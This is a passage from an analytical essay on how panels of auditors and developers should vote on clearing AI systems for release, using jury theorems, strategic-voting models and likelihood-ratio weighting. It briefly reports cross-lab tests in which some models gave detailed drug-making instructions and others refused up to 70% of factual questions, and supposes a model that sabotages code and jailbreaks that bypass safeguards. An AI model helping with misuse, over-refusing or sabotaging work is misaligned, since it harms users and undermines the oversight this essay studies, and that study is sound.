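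Developers have a serious reply, based on ownership and responsibility. The company did the work, paid for it, and may have to answer in court if something goes wrong. It would be odd to hold it responsible for a release that others forced on it over its objection. I find this a convincing reason to make the developer's no final (*t* = 1), but not to let its yes decide. Owning a car doesn't entitle anyone to drive it with faulty brakes, and holding a company responsible afterwards protects victims only if money can make up for the harm and the company has enough of it. The argument from rights therefore supports a rule of the form f(s,1), with *s* chosen on other grounds.

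### Testing the axioms on AI systems

The axioms are also unreliable as general standards of good judgement, because each of them can fail for AI systems.

Duality does not account for any difference in harm between the two errors. Suppose one of three auditors gets a model to produce working instructions for making a pathogen, while the other two find nothing. Under duality and anonymity, the two outvote the one, however much harm the pathogen could do.

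Independence is a poor rule when AI systems share parts. Suppose a hospital is considering two chatbots built on the same base model, and an auditor finds a phrasing that makes the first disclose patient records. The flaw may well be in the base model, but under independence the hospital can't use the finding when it decides about the second chatbot. Nor can it consider the auditor's verdicts on other systems, which help show how informative the auditor's approval is. If an auditor has approved everything for years, one more approval tells us little. Samet and Schmeidler acknowledge that independence is untenable when a group elects a committee of fixed size, because the candidates must then be compared, and they prove that the axiom rules out such limits. A regulator that would accept either of two automated trading systems, but not both at once, would have the same difficulty.

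Auditors also differ in skill and access, so there is little reason to require anonymity, which treats their verdicts as interchangeable. On a question about pathogens, the verdict of a biosecurity laboratory that has tested the model should count for more than that of a software consultancy that has read the developer's report. There is also little reason to require neutrality, which treats all systems alike, when the systems differ in what they can do. A panel that used the same threshold for a spelling checker and for a system that operates laboratory equipment would be too strict with the first or too lax with the second.

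Even monotonicity, which seems the safest of these axioms, can fail, because one more approval can make it more likely that a system is unsafe. Suppose ten auditors have the running panel's error rates and usually err independently. In one case in twenty, though, something has spoiled all their tests, perhaps because the questions leaked into the model's training data, and all ten approve whether or not the system is safe. If nine auditors approve a system and one objects, the chance that it is unsafe is about 1 in 850,000, because the objection shows that the tests were not spoiled. If all ten approve, the chance is about 1.4%. A decision-maker with the 1% limit should therefore accept the first system and refuse the second or, better, investigate the tests. This matters less for small panels. With three auditors, nearly a third of all cases would have to involve spoiled tests before a unanimous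 approval became more worrying than a vote of two to one.

### Developers that test each other

The voting model does fit one arrangement, in which several developers examine one another's systems, because each developer is then both a judge and, through its system, a candidate. With two developers (*n* = 2), duality allows only f(1,1), under which each decides about its own system, and f(2,2), under which each decides about the other's.

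In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, without a voting rule. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards so the tests could run. The Claude models did well at following the developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions and were often wrong when they answered.

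Anthropic's half of the joint tests found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI said the results broadly matched its own research priorities. It also valued Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, such as whistleblowing, because they went beyond its usual tests.

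A rival's tests also miss some weaknesses. In some of OpenAI's tests, its testers replayed conversations to Claude that they had designed to defeat OpenAI's models. Claude may have done well partly because nobody had looked for its particular weaknesses, and OpenAI warns against treating the scores as a strict comparison. Neither company had to decide whether the other's models should be deployed, because all of them were already on the market.

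Elon Musk, who heads the developer SpaceXAI, has proposed that rival labs review frontier AI models before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reported the idea in July 2026, including Musk's view that governments should intervene only as a last resort. Musk repeated the proposal in September, saying that rivals would check a developer's work instead of the developer checking its own. Cooperativa's *Elon Musk propuso "inmediato" testeo mutuo de seguridad entre los gigantes* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Chinese companies among the participants he suggested.

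OpenAI and Anthropic had already discussed a more limited scheme, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary of that reporting, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says the agreement would have been legally binding but covered only models already on sale, and that each company promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies abandoned the agreement for unknown reasons and describes some likely obstacles. A tester learns a competitor's weaknesses and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a rival would also make a company's legal position much worse if it released the system anyway.

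Letting competitors block one another's products would also raise antitrust questions. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) that the companies need no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, but two senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about certain dangers. Voting on whether a rival may sell its product goes much further than sharing a test result.

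### Leaving out the self-vote

If developers did vote on one another, an obvious precaution would be to ignore what each says about itself. Economists study this idea as *impartial selection*. In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (2013), Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin consider a group that must give a prize to one of its members, with each member nominating someone else. A rule for choosing the winner is impartial if no member's nomination can affect whether that member wins. They prove that no impartial rule can guarantee both that a member nominated by all the others wins and that a member nominated by nobody loses.

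With three developers, no impartial rule can provide even the first guarantee. Suppose A nominates B, B nominates C, and C nominates A. Somebody must win, so say it is A. If A had nominated C instead, both of the others would have nominated C, and C would have had to win. A's own nomination therefore affects whether A wins, so the rule isn't impartial. The same argument works if B or C wins.

Any number of AI systems can be cleared for deployment. Under a consent rule, a developer's opinions about other systems never affect its own result, so the rule only has to ignore the developer's self-assessment. It does so exactly when *s* + *t* = *n* + 2. With four developers, f(3,3) requires approval from two of the three rivals, and f(4,2) requires it from all three. The impossibility returns if a government wants to award a single contract to the developer with the safest system.

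Impartiality removes only part of the conflict of interest. Holzman and Moulin assume that people care only about whether they win, not about who wins if they don't. But a developer gains when a regulator keeps a competitor off the market, even if the result for its own system is the same. It might also approve a rival's system in the hope of getting the same favour in return. Ehsan warns that mutual certification by two dominant companies could keep out smaller ones without making anything much safer. Ignoring self-votes removes the most obvious bias but leaves the incentives to block rivals and to trade approvals.

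### Where voting still helps

Voting is better for choosing the standard than for finding out whether a system meets it. The 1% limit in the running example depends on how much worse a false clearance is than a false block, which no test can establish. People who bear the risk can reasonably disagree about this. Anonymity, which means counting votes equally regardless of who cast them, is attractive here because nobody's interests should count for less merely because they know less about machine learning.

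Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply voting theory to the whole process of building an AI system. The first collective decision in that process is whether to build or deploy AI for a given purpose at all. Some people may object to a use however well the system performs, and favourable audits would not resolve that objection. Later decisions include what to train the system to do and how to trade safety against accuracy and cost. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the general public, and suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent people who lack technical knowledge.

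Bachmann and colleagues also accept that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages. They want the public to settle these weights democratically too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, because otherwise experts or companies could use technical arguments to override the public. They don't propose a particular institution. This division of labour would let the public set a limit on risk without having to judge test results, and would leave the auditors with the factual question of whether a particular system is within that limit.

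## How many approvals to require: majority, unanimity and veto

If the auditors' job is to establish a fact, a decision-maker can treat their verdicts as measurements that are sometimes wrong. The approval rule then only has to set how many favourable verdicts are enough, and its error rates can be calculated. This analysis leaves out the developer's own verdict for now.

### Condorcet's theorem

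The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result about majority voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. Suppose a group votes between two alternatives, one of which is correct, and each member is independently right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half. Then the majority is more likely to be right in larger groups (counting only odd sizes), and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. With three voters, that probability is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), so if each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

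A panel of three is far too small for near certainty, but its majority verdict can still be more accurate than a single auditor's. Condorcet's condition that each voter be right more often than not is too weak to ensure that the panel catches unsafe systems. Nine in ten of the systems in the running example are safe, so an auditor who approved everything would be right 90% of the time and catch no unsafe systems. A later version of the theorem requires each voter to be right more often than not both when the system is safe and when it is unsafe, and requires the votes to be independent within each of those two cases. The panel in the running example meets these conditions. One auditor correctly judges 90% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones, while a majority of three correctly judges 97.2% and 89.6%.

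*Bridging Dependence* (2026) defines independence to mean that neither the other voters nor any external factor influences a vote. Real auditors often don't meet this condition. In one test of AI models as judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth about two independent votes.

The competence condition can fail too, when a danger is so obscure that most competent auditors would miss it. A majority vote is then less likely to catch the danger than a single auditor. Suppose a model sabotages one unusual kind of code, and each of three auditors has a 30% chance of noticing. A majority will notice only 21.6% of the time. If one objection is enough to stop the system, the panel catches the flaw 65.7% of the time.

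### One, two or three approvals

Each of the three auditors in the running example approves an unsafe system with probability 0.2. If one approval is enough, the panel stops an unsafe system only when all three auditors object (0.8³ = 0.512), so 48.8% of unsafe systems get through. If the rule requires two approvals, 10.4% get through, because either exactly two auditors err (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096) or all three do (0.2³ = 0.008). If it requires all three, 0.8% get through. Each auditor approves a safe system with probability 0.9, so the same calculations with 0.9 in place of 0.2 give the share of safe systems that pass, and the rest are falsely blocked.

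| Approvals required | False clearances, as a share of unsafe systems | False blocks, as a share of safe systems | Per 1,000 systems: unsafe cleared / safe blocked | Best rule if one false clearance is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 48.8% | 0.1% | 49 / 1 | 0.02 to 0.63 false blocks |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 10 / 25 | 0.63 to 23 false blocks |
| Three of three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 1 / 244 | 23 to 820 false blocks |

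The last column comes from comparing neighbouring rows. Among 1,000 systems, requiring a third approval stops, on average, 9.6 more unsafe systems and blocks 218.7 more safe ones. This is worthwhile if one false clearance is at least as bad as 218.7/9.6 ≈ 23 false blocks. The decision-maker in the example considers a false clearance 99 times as bad as a false block, and so should require all three approvals. Someone who considers it ten times as bad should accept a majority, and someone who considers it more than 820 times as bad should refuse every system, because even three approvals would not be reassuring enough.

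*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) makes the same kind of comparison for the design of companies and whole economies, using two organisations with two evaluators each. In a *polyarchy*, either evaluator can accept a project alone, and the second reviews whatever the first rejected. In a *hierarchy*, both must accept. If each evaluator accepts a project with probability *p*, a polyarchy accepts it with probability *p*(2 − *p*) and a hierarchy with probability *p*². With the error rates of the panel in the running example, the polyarchy would accept 99% of good projects and 36% of bad ones, and the hierarchy 81% and 4%.

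The two organisations treat a project differently only when the evaluators disagree about it. Sah and Stiglitz show that the hierarchy is therefore better exactly when such projects are not worth accepting on average. Likewise, majority and unanimity among three auditors differ only over systems with two approvals and one objection. In the running example, 4.2% of those systems are unsafe, well over the 1% limit. The share is only 2.4% among systems examined by a single auditor, who approved them.

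The average success rate of majority voting overstates how reliable a narrow majority is. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when the vote is eight to six.

The rule in the table's top row can come about by accident, though nobody would knowingly choose it for a dangerous system. If a developer may go from one auditor to the next and publish only the verdict it likes, the result is a polyarchy, because a single approval is enough.

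Adding auditors can reduce both false clearances and false blocks. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough fallible evaluators, arranged in suitable layers, could screen projects perfectly as long as their judgements are better than random. They find that only the cost of so many evaluations prevents this. If five auditors with the example panel's error rates examine each system and at least four must approve, false clearances come to 0.7% and false blocks to 8.1%, both lower than under unanimity among three. This assumes that the two new auditors don't repeat the others' mistakes.

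Panels of AI models give some evidence about thresholds, because researchers can check their verdicts against known answers. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged whether other models' outputs were valid, and they were generally too ready to agree. Majority voting left a maximum error of 14.8% across six sets of outputs. When four objections were enough to reject an output, the maximum fell to 2.8%. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested unanimous panels on database queries. Some judges acting alone passed more than 60% of the incorrect queries. Requiring unanimity among two or three strong judges removed a substantial share of the incorrect queries and still let most of the correct ones through. Checking a query is far easier than auditing a frontier model, so the thresholds won't transfer. But if judges of any kind are lenient, that is a good reason to require more than a bare majority.

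### Auditors who think about being decisive

The table assumes that all auditors vote according to what they find. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that unanimity can give voters a reason not to. They studied criminal juries, which must be unanimous to convict, a rule meant to protect the innocent. Under that rule, a juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote to convict. Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007) reports Feddersen's explanation that a juror who leans towards innocence, but assumes the others know things he or she doesn't, may vote to convict and so leave the decision to the group. If every juror reasons like this, unanimity can produce more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than majority voting. Enlarging the jury can make wrongful convictions even more likely.

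An auditor with alarming test results could likewise reason that an objection matters only if everyone else has approved, and that in that case the tests are probably misleading. This reasoning fails in the running panel because one bad result leaves a 4.2% chance that the system is unsafe even when the other two approve, so an auditor who shares the 1% limit will object honestly. Auditors start to have a reason to approve despite bad results when the rule is stricter than they themselves think sensible.

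Suppose twelve auditors with the usual error rates regard a false clearance as only nine times as bad as a false block, and so would accept a 10% chance that a system is unsafe. If they voted honestly under unanimity, they would block 72% of safe systems. But an auditor with a bad result prefers to approve, because eleven honest approvals would outweigh that result. They can't all do this every time, because then the approvals would carry no information. In the stable outcome, each auditor with a bad result approves 76% of the time. At that rate, eleven approvals and one bad result leave exactly a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, so the auditor has nothing to gain by behaving differently.

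When auditors vote this way, the panel clears 7.7% of unsafe systems and blocks 25% of safe ones. If the rule required only seven approvals of the twelve, honest voting would be stable, and the panel would clear 0.4% of unsafe systems and block 0.05% of safe ones. Under unanimity, a panel of three such auditors would clear only 3.4% of unsafe systems, so adding nine more makes the unanimity rule less safe.

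People do sometimes vote like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three and six, and under unanimity a large fraction of the subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The groups' decisions matched the theory less well.

The argument probably doesn't apply in its simple form to organisations that publish reasons and answer for their verdicts. Jurors don't have to explain their votes, but an auditor that describes a successful attack on a model's safeguards and then declares the model fit for release has to justify this to its readers and future clients, and perhaps one day to a court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even a slight wish to be sincere can outweigh strategy in a large electorate, where one vote rarely decides the outcome. This is little help with three auditors, because in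 the running example the other two both approve in 73% of cases, and under unanimity the third vote then decides the outcome. Sincere verdicts therefore have to depend mainly on auditors' concern for their reputations.

Feddersen himself warned against using the result to abolish unanimous juries, since his model left out discussion. He said the voting rule would not matter if jurors shared everything they knew. But people do not always share everything. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) proves that unanimity supports completely honest discussion only when everyone knows that all members would want the same decision given the same evidence.

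Their example also applies to auditors. Suppose two cautious auditors will approve a system only if all three sets of tests come out clean, while a more relaxed third would approve it if at least one set did. The relaxed auditor finds a problem. Reporting it changes the decision only when the other two have clean results, and in that case the relaxed auditor wants the system approved, so it does better to hide the problem. Majority voting can discourage this if the auditors are unsure how cautious the others are, because a false report may persuade the others to approve a system that the liar wants rejected. If approval must be unanimous, the liar can avoid that outcome by voting no.

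AI auditors differ in how much risk they will accept, and confidentiality terms keep some of their evidence private even when they publish their reasons. They are unlikely to approve a system they believe is dangerous. But it seems more plausible that an auditor who knows its "no" would stop a launch will describe a bad result as a limitation or as a recommendation for the next version.

### The most optimistic developer and the most cautious auditor

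If self-assessment decides, each developer needs only its own approval. Where a single release is enough to do the harm, this works like a rule that requires approval from only one auditor. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several agents could each take a step that affects everybody. They all want what is best for everyone, but their estimates of the step's value contain random errors. If each acts on its own judgement, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic of them thinks it worthwhile. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, decided that a few "could do little harm" and released them. Rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

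If each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Suppose several developers have each built a model that can help design a pathogen, one public release would give everyone that ability, and each developer misjudges an unsafe model 20% of the time, as each auditor on the panel in the running example does. The table compares the result with the effect of giving every auditor a veto.

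| Number who can act alone | Some developer releases an unsafe model | Some auditor vetoes a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 27% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% |

This calculation assumes that no developer is greedy or biased. The running panel's developer approves 90% of unsafe systems, and with two such developers the chance that at least one releases an unsafe system is 99%. This is a strong reason against letting developers decide by self-assessment when any one of them could release the danger. The number of developers matters much less when the harm is limited to one product's users. For example, a faulty medical chatbot is no more likely to hurt its users because four competitors have also built chatbots.

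A developer could allow for the unilateralist's curse by requiring stronger evidence before releasing a system. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, each of two agents should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error above zero. With four agents, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. To set its threshold, a developer would have to know how many others faced the same choice. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a majority vote among those able to act, but note that it is biased because it leaves out anyone who decided early on that the project was a bad idea and so never developed the means to carry it out. Among AI companies, the vote would exclude those that had thought a capability too dangerous to build. Requiring approval from outside auditors avoids that bias and does not depend on rivals coordinating.

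Critics object that much progress has come from people who acted alone against the majority, and one forum reply is titled *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with his access would presumably have disagreed. They reply that lone actors' successes may be more memorable than their failures, and that past societies may have suppressed dissent so heavily that the curse did some good by offsetting it. The objection is a good defence of whistleblowers, but it is much weaker for a company launching a product, because the company is under commercial pressure to act rather than to keep quiet.

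Vetoes produce the opposite error, blocking safe systems, which Bostrom and colleagues call *spoiling*. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, because the most pessimistic auditor now decides. As the table shows, ten auditors with a veto each would block nearly two thirds of safe systems, though each objects to only a tenth of them.

With the running example's numbers, giving each of three auditors a veto is still the best rule for someone who thinks one false clearance is as bad as 99 false blocks. With larger panels, that person does better requiring less than unanimity, such as four approvals from five auditors or seven from ten. Requiring seven of ten would clear only 0.09% of unsafe systems and block 1.3% of safe ones, again assuming the auditors' errors are independent.

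### After a split verdict

When a decision-maker has two approvals and one objection, the easiest next step is usually to check the objection before deciding. If the dissenting auditor says that a certain prompt makes the model give dangerous instructions, the others can try the prompt. Checking is better than outvoting the dissenter or deferring to an objection that may come from a mistake in the test.

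If that leaves the matter open, the decision-maker can bring in more auditors. In the running example, one more approval lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 4.2% to just under 1%, and a second lowers it to 0.2%. Suppose the rule is to clear a system at once if approval is unanimous, send every system with a two-to-one approval to two new auditors, and clear it only if both approve. False blocks then fall from 27.1% to 7.4%, while false clearances rise from 0.8% to 1.2%. At 99 to one, the total harm from errors falls by more than 40%, and only 23% of systems need the extra auditors.

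Panels of AI judges also err most when the vote is close. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), seven models judged whether computer code was correct. The panel wrongly rejected 7.5% of correct code when the vote was clear, but 33.7% when it was close. Wrong acceptances also rose, from 39.1% to 53.6%.

Letting auditors answer "the evidence conflicts" as well as yes or no helps, provided the counting rule doesn't let the other votes override that answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 cases in which a panel of three AI judges gave a definite verdict on conflicting evidence. In 13, one judge declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. In the other 14, all three judges made the same mistake, which no counting rule could have corrected.

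Restricting a system to vetted users changes both the benefit *B* and the harm *H*. Suppose it halves *B* but cuts *H* to a tenth. The limit, *B*/(*B* + *H*), then rises from 1% to 4.8%, so a system with a two-to-one approval, at 4.2%, qualifies for restricted use though not for general release. This works only if the restriction reduces the harm, and it does little if the worry is that the model will sabotage the vetted users' own work.

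Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares four ways of releasing a model that can be used for both attack and defence: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, publication of the model's weights with safeguards, and publication with hardly any restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions, because withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to a similar capability. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer's choice between public release and giving defenders a head start. Giving the head start was better in 80% to 95% of simulations, and most often for Anthropic's step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which brought the largest jump in offensive ability.

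The decision-maker can also pass a split verdict to another body. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that a company's board could review the risks of a release itself, check existing reviews or commission a new one from outside. An auditor has less reason to soften an objection if it leads to a second look than if it ends the project. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) finds a similar effect after adding the possibility of a mistrial to the jury model, so that a divided jury no longer means an acquittal. It identifies general conditions under which jurors then have no reason to vote against their own judgement, and under which unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

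Somebody has to decide in advance whether the developer may release the system while the second body deliberates. If it may, the system could cause harm before the body decides, and a model whose weights are public can't be recalled. If the developer has to wait, each objection works as a temporary veto, and a mistaken one delays the release.

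## Weighting each verdict by its error rates

Counting approvals gives every auditor the same influence. That is reasonable for the panel in the running example, whose three auditors are equally accurate, but real auditors differ in accuracy, and a developer's verdict deserves a different weight from an auditor's. A decision-maker who knows how often each party errs can weight the verdicts accordingly and calculate from them how likely the system is to be unsafe.

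### Odds and likelihood ratios

The *odds* that a system is safe are the probability that it is safe divided by the probability that it is not. In the running example, nine systems in ten are safe, so the odds before any verdict are 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the odds are *o*, the probability that the system is unsafe is 1/(1 + *o*), so the decision-maker's 1% limit corresponds to odds of 99.

The *likelihood ratio* of a verdict is how many times more probable that verdict is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe. An auditor on the panel clears 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so a clearance has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a system is safe after a verdict equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A clearance therefore raises odds of 9 to 9 × 4.5 = 40.5, which matches the earlier count of 810 safe systems cleared for every 20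 unsafe ones.

| Verdict | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor says yes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | +1.50 |
| Auditor says no | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | −2.08 |
| Developer says yes | 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.10 |
| Developer says no | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the verdict carries no information. The developer's yes has a ratio close to 1 because the developer says yes to nearly every system. The developer's no is the most informative verdict in the table.

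### The best rule for independent verdicts

If the parties err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each verdict becomes a number of points for or against the system:

log(odds of safety) = log(prior odds) + the sum of log(likelihood ratio) over all verdicts

The decision-maker accepts the system if the total exceeds log(*H*/*B*), where *H* is the harm of a false clearance and *B* is the benefit lost in a false block. No other rule can do better on average, because for each possible set of verdicts this one picks whichever choice, accepting or blocking, has the smaller expected loss. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), the result follows easily from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about statistical tests.

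The limit can also include the prior odds. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, compare the product of the likelihood ratios with *H*/*B* divided by the prior odds. In the running example that is 99/9 = 11, so the verdicts together must multiply the odds of safety by more than 11.

Economists first proved the result for a simpler case, in which each voter's probability of being right, *p*, doesn't depend on which answer is correct. A yes then has the likelihood ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) and a no has the inverse, so the same weight, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), works for both. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) both derive this rule.

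Shapley and Grofman illustrate this weighting with five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right only 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best two alone. The optimal weights are 2.20 for each of the best two and 0.41 for each of the others. With these weights, the best two decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. This raises the accuracy to 92.7%, so even weak opinions help if their weights are small enough.

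A person's influence on the group's decision depends on everyone's weights, even though each weight depends only on its holder's accuracy. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The third should decide alone, because that person's weight of 0.85 exceeds the other two combined (0.20 + 0.41). If the first person's accuracy improves to 65%, their weight rises to 0.62, and the best rule becomes a simple majority.

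Auditors and developers don't fit the simpler case, because they may be much better at recognising safe systems than unsafe ones. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the general rule, which allows each person's error rate to differ depending on which option is correct. *Is Diversity in Capabilities Desirable When Adding Decision Makers?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2016) gives medical examples. It describes the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as typically more reliable for patients who have the disease than for healthy ones, and biopsies and CT scans as about equally reliable for both.

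### The running panel

The rule gives these results for the main combinations of verdicts:

| Auditors | Developer | Odds of safety | Probability that the system is unsafe | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three yes | Yes | 902 | 0.11% | qualifies |
| Three yes | No | 82 | 1.2% | refused |
| Two yes, one no | Yes | 25 | 3.8% | refused |
| Two yes, one no | No | 2.3 | 31% | refused |
| One yes, two no | Yes | 0.70 | 59% | refused |

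The third row is the case that opened the discussion. The odds that the system is safe are 9 × 4.5 × 4.5 × 0.125 × 1.1 ≈ 25 to 1, which leaves about a 3.8% probability that it is unsafe, so it fails although three of the four parties approved it. Without the developer's approval, that probability would be 4.2%, as before. The developer's approval therefore lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point, while the one auditor's objection raises it from the roughly 0.1% it would have been had that auditor also approved.

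Only approval by all four is enough, so the optimal rule for this decision-maker is the consent rule f(4,1). Among 1,000 systems, it clears an average of 0.7 unsafe ones and blocks 250 safe ones. A rule that requires unanimity only among the auditors clears 0.8 unsafe systems and blocks 244 safe ones. At 99 to one, including the developer's verdict reduces the total harm from errors by less than half a percent.

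The best consent rule depends on how much worse a false clearance is than a false block. Someone who considered it only 20 times as bad would require odds of 20, so they would accept the system in the third row, whose odds are 25. They would also accept a system that all three auditors had cleared and the developer had not. These decisions follow the rule f(3,2), under which everyone has one vote and three votes are enough. Giving the developer an equal vote can therefore be correct, but only for particular error rates and particular judgments of how bad each error is.

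### Why one weight per voter is not enough

Giving each party one weight for both answers, based on how often it is right, causes a serious error on the running panel. The developer is right on 90.1% of systems, because most are safe and it approves nearly all of them, while each auditor is right on 89%. The formula for the simpler case would therefore give the developer's vote the most weight. With two clearances, one objection and the developer's yes, the decision-maker would calculate a 0.15% chance that the system was unsafe, instead of the correct 3.8%, and would accept the system.

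A single weight per party can work if the pass mark is adjusted too. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that the optimal score for yes-or-no votes equals a constant plus one weight for each yes. A party's weight is its points for a yes minus its points for a no. In the running example, the weight is 3.58 for an auditor and 2.40 for the developer, and a system needs 10.94 of a possible 13.15 points to pass.

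The developer appears to have two thirds of an auditor's influence, even though its yes is almost worthless, because its weight includes the penalty it avoids by not saying no. The weights also give the wrong result when the developer says nothing. Three auditor clearances are then worth 10.75 points, just short of the pass mark, so the system fails as if the developer had objected, even though the chance that it is unsafe is only 0.12%. Keeping separate points for yes and no avoids this problem, since silence then leaves the score unchanged.

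### Asking for more than yes or no

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how strong an auditor's evidence is. Ben-Yashar and Danziger point out that a voter who is 51% sure of a proposal casts the same vote as one who is 99% sure. They prove that weighted voting is optimal in general only if each person's evidence can take at most two strengths, or three if people may abstain.

Suppose the auditors on the running panel say whether an objection concerns a serious finding or a minor one. They make minor objections to 8% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, and serious objections to 2% of safe systems and 70% of unsafe ones. Their overall objection rates are still 10% for safe systems and 80% for unsafe ones. If one auditor objects, the other two clear the system and the developer says yes, the chance that the system is unsafe is 0.6% when the objection is minor and 15% when it is serious.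 The same three-to-one vote should therefore lead to acceptance if the objection is minor and refusal if it is serious.

Auditors could instead report a probability, but then the decision-maker must count the prior odds only once. An auditor on the panel who starts from the same prior odds of 9 would put the odds of safety at 40.5 after finding nothing wrong, and at 1.125 after finding a problem. If two auditors find nothing wrong and the third finds a problem, multiplying their odds gives 1,845, which makes the system look almost certainly safe. But that product counts the prior odds three times. Dividing by 9 twice gives the correct odds of 22.8, far below the limit of 99.

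### Where the error rates come from

Planting faults is the most direct way to measure an auditor's error rates. A regulator could train a dangerous habit into some copies of a model, mix them with clean copies, and count how many of each kind the auditor clears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does the equivalent calculation for AI judges, using cases with known answers. The regulator can then use the measured rates to estimate how common unsafe systems are. In the running example, one auditor on the panel objects to 17% of all systems. If it objects to 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, the share of unsafe systems is (0.17 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 10%.

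Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. An auditor's error rates can also depend on the system being audited. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes. The paper recommends measuring each judge's error rates separately for each model it judges, and auditors that use AI judges should probably do the same.

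The reference answers must also be right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that if they contain errors, the estimated rates measure agreement with whoever supplied the answers. Suppose experts classify the running example's systems, recognise 90% of the unsafe ones, and wrongly call 5% of the safe ones unsafe. If the auditor's errors are independent of theirs, an auditor who objects to 80% of truly unsafe systems will object to only 57% of those the experts call unsafe. A decision-maker who knows the experts' error rates can correct for this.

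Later incidents provide evidence only about systems that were released. If the rule requires unanimity, every auditor has cleared every released system, so incidents can't show which auditors are better. Majority voting also distorts the record. On the running panel, each auditor clears 20% of all unsafe systems but 69% of the unsafe systems that the majority lets through. Incidents also provide no direct evidence about false blocks, because nobody sees how a refused system would have behaved.

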